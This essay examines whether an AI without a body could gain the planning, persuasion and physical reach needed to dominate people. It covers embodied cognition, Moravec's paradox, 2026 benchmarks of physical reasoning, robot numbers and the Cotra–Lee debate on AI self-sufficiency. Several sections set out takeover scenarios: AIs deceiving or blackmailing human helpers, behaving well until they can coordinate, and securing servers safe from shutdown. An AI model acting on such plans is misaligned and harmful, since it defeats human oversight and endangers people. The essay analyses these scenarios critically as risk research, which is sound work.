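None of the lists of dangerous abilities includes having a body, but most include planning, persuasion or research. If a mind could learn these only by living in a body, an AI would need a body to acquire them. Supporters of embodied cognition, a tradition in philosophy, psychology and robotics, hold that thinking depends on perceiving the world and moving through it. If they are right, an AI without a body might never become capable enough to dominate anyone, however many machines or helpers it could direct.

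Claims that intelligence needs a body vary in strength. The strongest is that nothing can be intelligent without a body, which would rule out a bodiless strategist. A more moderate claim is that a mind without a body could be intelligent but could not understand the world as humans do. This would rule out a bodiless strategist only if dominance required human-like understanding. The weakest claim is just that physical skills, such as walking or surgery, require a body, which has little bearing on planning or persuasion.

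### Dreyfus and Brooks

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that AI researchers had misunderstood everyday intelligence. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) begins with the problem of relevance, which is how a program can know which facts matter in a given situation. Dreyfus thought this was the real difficulty in giving a program common sense, whereas Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, believed it would be enough to store a few million facts about objects and their uses. One version of the relevance problem is the frame problem: when something in the world changes, a program has to work out which of its stored facts still hold.

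Minsky proposed to solve the problem of relevance with "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts normally relevant there. But the program would have to recognise that it was dealing with a birthday party before it could use that frame. It would need another frame to recognise this, another to select that one, and so on without end.

Following the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus argues that people escape this regress because skill changes how things look to them. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom, attends to the marks on the blackboard, and opens a window when the room gets too warm, without consulting a list. What stands out to the teacher depends on human needs, body size and ways of moving. Dreyfus concludes that an intelligent program would need "a model of a body very much like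 ours", with desires, pains and a cultural background, and he thought nobody had a chance of building one.

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, reached a related view through engineering. Earlier robots planned their movements using an internal description of their surroundings, which went out of date as soon as something moved. Brooks's robots kept checking their sensors instead, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". He also thought that higher intellect had to be built on perception and mobility, so he started with machines that resembled insects. Dreyfus considered Brooks's approach an important advance, but objected that the robots learned nothing and responded only to fixed features of their environment.

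The regress Dreyfus describes is a serious problem when programmers write a program's facts and frames by hand. A large language model learns what is relevant from examples, which makes it more like Dreyfus's teacher than like Minsky's program. Dreyfus's example is a horse bettor who can see that a horse's allergy to goldenrod, or a jockey's quarrel with the owner, might decide a race. People often write about noticing such things, so a system could learn from text to notice them, though perhaps not reliably. A strategist has to predict what will matter to other people, and can do so without sharing their concerns. This would answer Dreyfus's possible objection that nothing would matter to the system itself. His argument also does not strictly require a physical body, since he asks only for a model of one.

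Brooks's view is also more compatible with bodiless intelligence than his robots suggest. *Brooks*, a set of notes on his work from the University at Buffalo, says he rejected internal representations for "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". According to the notes, this implies that representations might still suit language, problem solving, reasoning and memory, the abilities most relevant to strategy. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, finds Brooks's approach promising for intelligent agents but not for conscious ones, and therefore not for human-like AI. On that view, a system can be fully intelligent without being much like a human.

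*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposes studying agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases. This keeps the plausible part of Brooks's position, that an agent should deal with a real environment, but drops the requirement that the environment be physical.

### Neuroscientists and roboticists

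The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) collects neuroscientists' views on what AI lacks without a body. Some of the interviews may be a few years old, since the example of a large model in one of them is GPT-4, from 2023. Matthew Whiteway of Columbia University thinks AI may struggle to generalise without a body, because training only on text or images misses how senses such as vision and touch interact. Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London is partly inclined to think that human-like general intelligence requires a body, but he adds that a very realistic digital world might substitute for one if the system had goals there.

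Others see less of a problem. Timothy Dunn of Duke University expects more powerful AI to need large amounts of unlabelled data of several kinds, which is a requirement for training data rather than for a body. Jianhua Cang of the University of Virginia argues that AI need not work like a brain to be useful, just as an aeroplane does not fly as birds do but carries heavy loads between continents better than any bird. Likewise, an AI could be a formidable strategist, and therefore dangerous, without thinking as people do.

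In *Why AI can't ever reach its full potential without a physical body* (2020), the computer scientist Mark Lee imagines Sally saying that John likes Zoe but thinks Zoe finds him unsuitable. To follow her, a listener has to keep track of what Sally thinks, what John thinks, and what John thinks Zoe thinks. Lee argues that this requires a sense of self, which in turn requires a body with its own point of view. Despite the broad title, his argument concerns only social AI, but it is relevant to strategy because persuasion and coalition-building depend heavily on understanding people.

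The weak step in Lee's argument is the claim that understanding other people requires a bodily self. A young campaign manager can learn what worries pensioners without having been old. Lee could answer that the manager has at least been tired and ill, and can imagine the rest. That answer works if the only way to predict people is to imagine being in their place, but a system that has read millions of accounts of how people reacted might predict them from those accounts instead.

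### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution having refined perception and movement for far longer than abstract thought.

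Erdil (2024) develops this explanation in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, far too few to specify the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's general design and its methods of learning, leaving the details to experience. The brain should be best at skills that are both ancient and valuable for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. These skills look easy because nearly everyone has them to a similar degree, whereas the best mathematicians far outperform the average person at mathematics.

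Erdil predicts from this picture, which he calls speculative, that AI should automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and substantial parts of high-level management before it can do the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. If so, an AI would probably acquire many of the abilities listed as dangerous while it was still physically clumsy. Moravec's paradox, which a critic might cite to show that robots are hard to build, therefore also makes a clever AI without a working body more likely.

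Moravec's paradox gives less support to the view that AI will gain all strategic abilities early. Judging other people's motives is also an old skill, so by Moravec's reasoning it might be harder for AI than mathematics. Erdil thinks that basic communication, though old, came under little evolutionary pressure until human culture took off, so the prediction depends heavily on guesses about evolutionary history.

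The pattern may also be partly an illusion. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, so the tasks they do study are mostly those on which people and machines differ. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved rapidly in the early 2010s, and robotics could improve just as quickly.

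Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take the paradox as evidence that human intelligence is specialised for physical survival. If so, an AI that is good at mathematics and bad at walking is specialised differently from us, and its weakness at walking does not show that it lacks intelligence in general. But they hold that language alone is not enough for intelligence, and they favour systems that learn models of how the world behaves.

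### What models without bodies can do

Two benchmarks from late 2026 test how well AI models understand physical situations. Developers trained these models on large collections of text, images and code, not through physical experience in a body.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips. The answers depend on things the pictures imply but do not show, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or why someone stopped running after a bus. The models answered in their own words, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion set by the question's human author. Twenty people answered under the same conditions. The table gives the human scores alongside those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best overall score, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

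| Type of question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% |
| Physical and spatial | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| Social | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% |
| Abstract and contextual | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| All questions | 93.1% | 53.6% | 44.6% |

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only 15 per cent of those written, and only when every reviewer agreed on the answer, so the benchmark favours questions that people find easy. This helps to explain the high human score, but not why the models do so badly on the same questions.

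Guo and colleagues blamed only 5 per cent of the models' failures on faulty reasoning. In 53 per cent the model misjudged something visible, such as size or the direction someone was facing, and in 41 per cent it misjudged something hidden, such as a motive or an earlier event. Tools for inspecting the pictures raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent on a subset of 388 questions. But they barely reduced errors in which a model assumed that objects overlapping in a flat picture were lined up in space. Guo and colleagues explain that zooming in cannot restore the lost depth. However, people saw the same flat pictures and rarely had trouble with the physical and spatial questions. People must have something the models lack, and a lifetime of moving around in space is an obvious candidate.

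This is probably the best recent evidence for the claim about human-like understanding, but it does not isolate the effect of a body, because people differ from the models in many other ways, including how they learn. The models are also improving without bodies. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5 per cent on the full benchmark, Opus 5 scored 30.5, and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6.

The other benchmark, *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026), tests precise prediction. It shows models drawings of chain reactions involving balls, dominoes, pendulums and seesaws, and asks which of the people in the scene would die. The drawings come in pairs that differ in one quantity, such as the width of a counterweight, and the difference decides whether one person survives. A model that gives the same answer for both drawings is right about that person exactly half the time. On the full set of 854 drawings, four Claude models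 were right 57 to 61 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were right 75 per cent of the time.

A hint about the decisive step helped only a little in most cases. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates changed the scores of three Claude models by at most 6 percentage points, so difficulty reading the picture was not the main problem. When Ferrara supplied the decisive calculation and the quantities it required, the four Claude models' scores rose to between 82 and 86 per cent. The models could carry out the calculation but usually did not come up with it on their own. Some of the supplied quantities, such as the speed of a ball, do not appear in a still picture, so part of the improvement reflects new information.

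Ferrara did not test people on these drawings. The outcomes are so close to a tipping point that people might do badly too, in which case the low scores would be weak evidence about what a body provides. The models also had to answer without tools, which they can have outside the test. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code for generating and simulating the scenes, under Ferrara's direction and review. A model that misjudges a seesaw from a drawing may be able to program an accurate simulation of one, if it has the measurements and identifies the need for a simulation.

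Older results also suggest that physical understanding lags behind other abilities. *BabyVision* (2026) tested visual skills that children develop before they can speak, and concluded that a model can be strong at high-level reasoning and still lack basic visual skills. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) found that most models scored close to chance on questions about optics and changes of viewpoint, though it tested older models such as GPT-4o.

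These results make it hard to maintain that intelligence requires a body. One could reply by defining intelligence to require one, but that would not make a bodiless system any less able to plan or program. A better reply is that the models learned from people who have bodies. Gallego says that large models excel because "they were literally trained on us". This may show that intelligence could not have arisen in a world without bodies, but an AI that learned about the world second-hand could still use that knowledge against the people it came from. Neither benchmark required a model to move anything, so the results don't measure physical skill.

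### From no body to no strategic competence

The critic still has to show that poor physical understanding would make an AI a poor strategist. Neither benchmark tests this, and the answer probably differs between abilities.

Programming needs a body least. Code is text, and failed programs often produce error messages, so an AI can learn by trial and error without acting on the physical world. Research varies more. An AI can do mathematics or analyse data entirely on a computer, but a chemist also has to know why a reaction that should work in theory keeps failing in the lab.

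How well an AI without a body could persuade people depends on the medium. An AI that writes messages needs no face or voice, and it can learn from the enormous record of speeches, letters, advertisements and arguments that people have left, often with the responses to them. It would be at more of a disadvantage in a meeting, where much depends on noticing who is uncomfortable and who defers to whom. Guo and colleagues tested 25 models on questions about video clips, and 21 did worst on the social questions, although the clips were silent and gave them no speech to interpret.

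Planning probably suffers most when the plan is physical. Moving equipment through a port at night requires a good sense of weight and distance, and small errors can ruin the plan, whereas taking over a company through loans and share purchases requires little of that sense. Ferrara's results suggest that an AI making a physical plan may also be overconfident. Without help, the four Claude models put the decisive person's chance of death at either at least 80 per cent or at most 20 per cent in most cases, but these confident answers were right only 59 to 63 per cent of the time. A planner who doesn't know that their physical judgement is poor may see no need to run a simulation or ask an expert.

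### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The critic's strongest reply is that much practical knowledge was never recorded. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, we can know more than we can tell. A technician may hear that a pump is about to fail but be unable to describe the sound. A factory's manual may omit the adjustments that experienced workers make every morning, and soldiers may sense that a street is dangerous before they can say why. An AI that has read every manual and memoir would still lack this knowledge.

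Better documentation might not solve the problem if Dreyfus's account of skill is right. On his view, experts learn from experience to see finer differences between situations, each calling for a slightly different response, rather than storing that experience as a set of facts. Interviewing them would then recover only part of what they know, because they can't put the rest into words.

An AI does not always need a skill explained in words to learn it. People cannot fully explain how they recognise a cat, yet AI systems learned to do it from labelled pictures. Tacit knowledge is a much greater obstacle to learning from manuals than to learning from recordings of experts at work, but good recordings are often missing. A camera above a laboratory bench does not capture how hard a scientist presses or what a sample smells like, and failed experiments often go unpublished. Armies keep much of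 what they record secret, and a new weapon has no record of use. An AI might fill some of these gaps by experimenting, but physical processes would limit how fast it could learn, and it would have to accept the consequences of its mistakes.

How much a lack of tacit knowledge matters depends on the route to power. In the invented world with three routes, it would hinder both the robot and weapons routes, which rely on factories and workshops, but would hardly affect the money route. An AI could try to hire people who have the knowledge but, as with a hired strategist, it might not be able to tell whether they were doing the work well.

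## Acting on the physical world without a body

An AI that understood physical work perfectly would still need a way to do it. The usual answer is that it could get people to do the work or use their machines. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, imagines a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the Internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore also about a large population of AIs without bodies.

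### Skilled humans on another planet

The people in Karnofsky's comparison have bodies, but they are on a different planet from their targets. If they would still be dangerous, then doing harm does not require a body near the target. This answers the objection that an AI has no body, if that is the whole objection.

Karnofsky's comparison to people on another planet is persuasive partly because it assumes so much. He supposes that the AIs can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, that they are about as numerous as humanity, and that they coordinate against us. The people on the other planet have also spent their lives lifting, building and repairing things, which gives them a practical understanding that AI models seem to partly lack, judging by recent benchmarks. The comparison shows that lacking a body would not by itself make an AI with human skills harmless, but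 it doesn't show that an AI without a body would have those skills.

The strangers are also too far away for anyone on Earth to arrest them or cut off their electricity, whereas AIs run on servers in buildings that people own. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs. He thinks they would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories without risk of being shut down. He also thinks a large population of AIs could probably get one.

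The AIs would also be harder to cut off than a hostile planet. Governments that discovered such a planet could cut the link without losing anything they relied on. If AI systems already ran much of the economy, cutting them off would be very expensive, and officials might put it off until they were certain of the danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue similarly in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that an AI is not really trapped on its owner's servers if it can reach users or the Internet, because it could pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people to help. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Such bosses show that a commander need not be present, but a boss who goes to prison usually has an organisation already, with lieutenants who know him and enforcers who punish disobedience.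 An AI would have to build its organisation while running on its owner's servers.

### What each channel needs from other people

The simplest way for an AI to act on the physical world is to pay and instruct workers, who have a legal identity, can be on site and can do manual tasks. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that people already earn money in remote jobs and could use it to hire others in cities they will never visit. An AI could do the same as long as it could hold money, but a bank can freeze an account. Workers may also do the job badly, ask what it is for, or call the police. Dividing a project into innocent-looking tasks would make them less suspicious, but without knowing its purpose they would miss some problems that they could otherwise fix.

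Text from an AI can get people to go somewhere even when nobody pays them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, and other models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. But going to a parade takes an evening at most, so these cases are weak evidence about whether people would do something dangerous or illegal.

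An ally who knowingly works for an AI is more useful than a hired worker, because the ally can use judgement when the plan goes wrong. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. Allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, and the authorities would find it hard to detect a threat on property that a human officially owned. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the many users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, a flattering chatbot model, after OpenAI switched it off. But those users wanted a product back, and they took no risk by complaining. A promise of future reward also has little value until the AI looks likely to win, when it needs allies least, and an ally can change sides at any time.

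Institutions that follow AI advice offer much more, because they have staff, budgets, legal authority and permits. In the company that Sotala imagined, no employee dares to go against the AI, so it effectively directs the company although nobody has broken a rule. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI secretly advises a politician who wins an election. Officials can still overrule an adviser or consult a rival one, and politicians lose office. The AI can steer an institution only as far as its advice appears to serve the institution's own purposes, so it may have to spend years being useful before it can recommend anything unusual.

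An AI could command networked machines without having to persuade anyone. Another reader of Understanding AI described a warehouse where workers follow a computer's packing instructions, and a map service that a rogue AI could use to send large numbers of drivers wherever it liked. In both examples the AI would only have to send false instructions through equipment that other people own and users already trust. Timothy Lee, the journalist who writes the newsletter, called these good examples but had trouble seeing how anyone would get from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to taking over the world. Networked machines can do only the work they were designed for, and operators who notice something odd can disconnect them or return to manual control.

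Remotely operated equipment, such as drones and vehicles, is more flexible. The AI replaces the operator's skill, but other people still supply fuel, repairs and a working radio link. Karnofsky notes that if armies already used AIs to run many of their drones, the AIs could defend some piece of territory fairly easily. They could do so only until the drones' batteries or ammunition ran out, unless somebody or something resupplied them.

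Automated laboratories and factories let an AI make things it could not buy. It can supply designs and experimental procedures, but people normally load the materials, maintain the machines and handle unexpected problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. This depends on the AI getting its designs right after very few experiments. If it needed hundreds of experiments, it would also need steady supplies and assistants willing to keep helping, and it would be more likely to be caught.

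Of the ways an AI could act on the physical world, only general-purpose robots could eventually replace the people involved in all the others. For now, people build, charge and repair these robots.

In every case the AI supplies information, while somebody else supplies matter, energy or legal standing. The channels therefore all depend on the AI continuing to run. An AI that loses access to one bank can try another, and one suspicious worker need not end a campaign, but anyone who shut down the AI's servers would close every channel at once. An AI acting against its owners would need a secure place to run before most of the other channels were of lasting use.

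### Catastrophe, control and life without human labour

Critics often object that AIs need people to keep the electricity on. How much this matters depends on what the AI is supposed to achieve.

An AI may need only one attack and a few helpers to cause a catastrophe, and it does not need to survive. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* observes that an AI without robots could kill everybody, itself included. Dependence on human labour would deter an AI that planned carefully and wanted to keep running, but not one that misjudged how well it could manage alone, or a human user who gave no thought to the AI's future.

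Taking control is different, because a ruler can depend on the people it rules, as every human government does. The same post notes that an AI could gain sole control of the world without robots by enslaving people instead of killing them. Timothy Lee, who doubts that AI will soon do without human labour, accepts a version of this in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the major decisions and people wear cameras and get exact instructions through earpieces. He thinks this could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he doubts that people would put up with it.

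His doubt is reasonable, since workers such as those who run power stations can use strikes or sabotage as leverage over an AI in power. But they would have to act together, and an AI that controlled communications, wages and food could make that difficult.

An AI would need to be fully self-sufficient only to keep control after human labour had gone. If it killed everyone before it was self-sufficient, it would soon lose its power supply. The objection that AI depends on people for electricity is therefore strong against the claim that today's AI could wipe out humanity and keep running, but much weaker against the claim that an AI could cause a catastrophe or take control.

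### What self-sufficiency takes

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than AGI. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that, together with the machinery it depends on, could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI clever enough to do all the necessary work would still not qualify if it weren't connected to enough robots and factories. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition because forecasters must then say how quickly they expect industry to adopt AI.

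Machines wear out, so the AIs would first have to repair the power stations that run their chips and the buildings that house them. For a while they could run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more hardware. Cotra explains that, with something like today's technology, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power plants. They would also have to carry everything between these places, and make the robots and parts for the lithography machines. In the long run they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

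Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the present AI population, and Timothy Lee agreed. They disagree about how fast that number will fall.

| | Cotra | Timothy Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | | Less than 10 per cent |
| Median forecast | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | | 10 to 20 per cent |

Some of the gap is knowledge that nobody wrote down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this work, because automating it is profitable. She adds that AI may also become good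 enough at learning to start an unfamiliar task badly and improve by trial and error. Her first answer seems the stronger of the two for chip factories, where the profits are large. It is less convincing for the thousands of minor suppliers whose work nobody has much reason to record, and for those she relies on general-purpose robots.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI population would need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee does not, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If an essential mine is in Chile, someone has to be there when a machine fails, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a floor to connect a cable. Cotra points out that an AI that still needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce them or find that many volunteers.

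Participants in online debates about AI risk have suggested that an AI that had already killed most people could start much smaller, with a single robot, some solar panels and whatever chips it could scavenge. It would then not need to run a whole economy from the first day. But the robot would have to repair itself, and the supply of working lithography machines left behind would be limited, so the AI would still have to rebuild chip production before the scavenged parts ran out. Cotra also allows for an AI bypassing most of today's industry by using tiny self-replicating machines that resemble living cells. Nobody knows how to build those, so the probability of that route is hard to estimate.

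Self-sufficiency may also arrive without anyone noticing. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation in an industry. At *adequacy*, machines could produce at least something without people. At *parity*, removing the machines would slow the industry down more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would speed it up. Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if every farmer stopped work. Cotra thinks AI research may be close to adequacy but expects the production of chips, power and robots to get there later. People might not notice when an industry reaches adequacy, because they would have no reason to hand it over to machines that could only just run it.

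### Robots in 2026

The world already has millions of robots, but few of them could move to another site and repair a power line. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 that year. The IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports 542,000 installations in 2024. Its *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that Chinese factories use about 2 million robots, 4.5 times as many as factories in Japan, which has the next largest number. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics.

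Humanoid robots are the obvious candidates for work in places built for people, but there are far fewer of them, and estimates of how many are shipped vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026, China Economic Net) quotes the head of another Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments at more than 40,000. The highest count is about double the lowest, perhaps because the counts include different machines.

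The growth in humanoid robot shipments is clearer than their current number. Smart Analytics counted 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025. It expects about 60,000 in all of 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô in *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. The bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao (2026) in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*.

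Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. The table shows when the world would reach 100 million humanoids under different growth rates, assuming none wore out.

| Assumption | Year in which the total reaches 100 million |
|---|---|
| The stock of industrial robots keeps growing at 9 per cent a year | About 2060 |
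| Humanoid shipments grow at 70 per cent a year from 60,000 in 2026, the rate implied by the Smart Analytics forecast | 2039 |
| Humanoid shipments double every year from 60,000 in 2026 | 2036 |

The lower rows extrapolate from a very young industry, and few products grow that fast for a decade. Politics could also slow growth. In late July 2026, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots over national security and cybersecurity concerns, An ninh Thủ đô reports. But the table shows that robot numbers alone would not rule out Cotra's forecast, particularly if far fewer than 100 million robots were enough.

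Price is no longer the main obstacle either. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, took in about $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 robots, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. That is about $31,000 per robot, or less if some revenue came from other products. The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) values a record year of industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion. If that refers to the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, they also cost about $31,000 each.

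A robot's durability matters more than its purchase price. A $31,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs about $3 an hour before power and repairs. If it wears out after one 40-hour week, it costs $775 an hour. Lee thinks that current humanoids are not close to matching the cost and reliability of the human body, which can work for decades and heals when cut.

Robots still seem to cope poorly with unfamiliar tasks, which shipment counts do not measure. More than 70 per cent of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to industrial and commercial uses, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier, but An ninh Thủ đô adds that relatively few were doing economically valuable work. Cotra agrees that humanoids are not very useful yet, and she, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that software limits them more than hardware does. Lee puts more weight on the hardware, especially the difficulty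 of reproducing the human hand, whose sense of touch lets people pick things up without crushing them. Lee's view fits Moravec's paradox. If Cotra is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots far more useful.

Small differences in reliability would have a large effect on the number of human helpers needed. If a million robots each attempted 100 tasks a day and failed at 1 per cent of them, they would need a million rescues a day. That would take 20,000 people if each could manage 50. If the failure rate fell to 0.01 per cent, 200 people would be enough. Both numbers would be higher for Lee's scattered mines and cables, because the helpers would spend much of their day travelling. Lee also warns that the last improvements in reliability are slow and hard to predict. He says Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that the company will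 still need years to expand to most taxis.

### The objection from physical capital

Even if an AI had the skills, the money and some willing helpers, people would still own and guard the factories, mines, ports and weapons. Lee makes this objection in *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, an essay in Understanding AI. He argues that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them. When a reader compared AI to the Europeans who conquered North America, Lee replied that the Europeans had brought their guns with them, and that without modern tools or weapons they would have needed decades to make any.

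Lee also answered Karnofsky in the comments below the essay. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked how it would build an army. A large factory needs a permit in most of the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The workers would eventually realise that they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops might make rifles, but a global war also requires large weapons, which require large factories.

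This argument is stronger than the one from a missing body because it concerns what an AI's opponents have, not merely what the AI lacks. It also applies to several routes. Nintil's robot company handles the meeting with officials by hiring a chief of staff, but it would still have to explain a rapidly growing number of factories. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* accepts the difficulty and has its AI take over one country before building the robots. The post allows about a year for construction, which seems very optimistic given that it calls chip factories the main difficulty and expects the infrastructure to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. It concedes that hiding the construction could be hard and that the country would be most vulnerable to attack during this period.

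Time is the other half of the objection. *Contra EY*, a forum post that replies to Yudkowsky, lists how long earlier technologies took to mature:

- Aircraft took 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production.
- Submarines took 63 years from a proof of concept to the first one capable of sinking a warship.
- The atomic bomb came 40 years after Einstein's theory of relativity.
- Vaccines based on messenger RNA took 36 years from the first synthesis to mass manufacture.

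These periods overstate the minimum time needed, because for much of the time few people were working on the problem. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, and the United States used the bomb in 1945. But this shorter timeline also supports Lee, since the bomb project needed enormous factories, a large workforce and the protection of a state at war. An AI might design an experiment in seconds and still have to wait weeks for cells to grow or concrete to set. It could run many experiments in parallel only if it had many laboratories, so it would still face the problem of ownership.

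The objection that an AI would need too much time is weaker if the AI uses existing technology. The world already has drones, missiles and factories, and an AI that gained control of them would not have to invent anything. Its success would then depend on whether their owners let it take control.

### Handing over control for profit

Karnofsky expects people to give AIs most of the physical control they would need. In the scenario he considers most likely, companies run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, let them make high-level decisions, and perhaps put them in charge of vehicles, robots and military aircraft. Hostile AIs would then have no reason to build a secret army. They would behave well while people gave them more and more control, and act together when they had a good chance of winning. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think that AI companies might proudly put their systems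 in charge of fleets of robots.

This reply changes the starting point of Lee's objection. Officials would already have approved the factory, its human managers could attend the meetings, and the workers would have nothing to report because the factory would be making ordinary goods. People would still own the property on paper, but ownership would protect them only if they could still tell when the AI was misusing their property and could still run it without the AI.

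Lee accepts much of this. He calls it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, but admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do so. One reader objected that keeping AI out of the physical world would mean giving up a great deal of productivity. Another suggested that repair robots should take orders only from an on-site operator, who might supervise up to ten of them. A third replied that inspectors can detect human-level dexterity in a robot more easily than a wireless connection, and so preferred to ban dexterous robots. Either rule would have to apply worldwide, and each country would gain by exempting itself.

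Lee argues that complete automation may not be the most profitable option. A cheap robot bolted to the factory floor can often do 90 per cent of a job if a person brings it the parts, and a humanoid that could do the rest might cost more than the person. Firms would then automate 95 to 99 per cent of the work and keep people for the rest. Cotra expects competition among AI and chip companies to push automation much further, because people would be slowing down a very profitable industry.

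If Lee is right, firms could hand over most decisions to AI long before AI could do without human workers. People could still stop the machines by refusing to work, but they might no longer decide what the machines were for.

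## Whether an AI needs curiosity and other human drives

An AI with workers and machines would still have to find out many things that nobody had told it, such as which inspector asks awkward questions or why a shipment is late. People learn such things partly out of curiosity, so a critic might argue that an AI without curiosity would never learn enough to dominate anyone. Other critics make the same argument about emotions, consciousness or a will to survive.

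In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares distinguishes three things that people call curiosity:

- Something people enjoy and value for its own sake.
- A drive that evolution gave humans because it made them behave in useful ways.
- The useful behaviour itself, which includes noticing surprises and looking into them until one can explain them.

Only curious behaviour, and not the drive behind it, bears directly on an AI's power. A bank with a security flaw loses the same amount of money whether the thief found the flaw out of fascination or by working through a checklist. Soares thinks an AI with difficult aims would probably have to notice when something confuses it and investigate. It doesn't follow that the AI would feel a drive to do so or value discovery for its own sake. The drive is a narrower trait than the behaviour, so a critic who wants to show that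 curiosity is necessary has to mean the behaviour.

### What information is worth

Decision theory has a measure for the useful part of curiosity, called the value of information. It is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, which an agent weighs against the time and resources needed to learn it.

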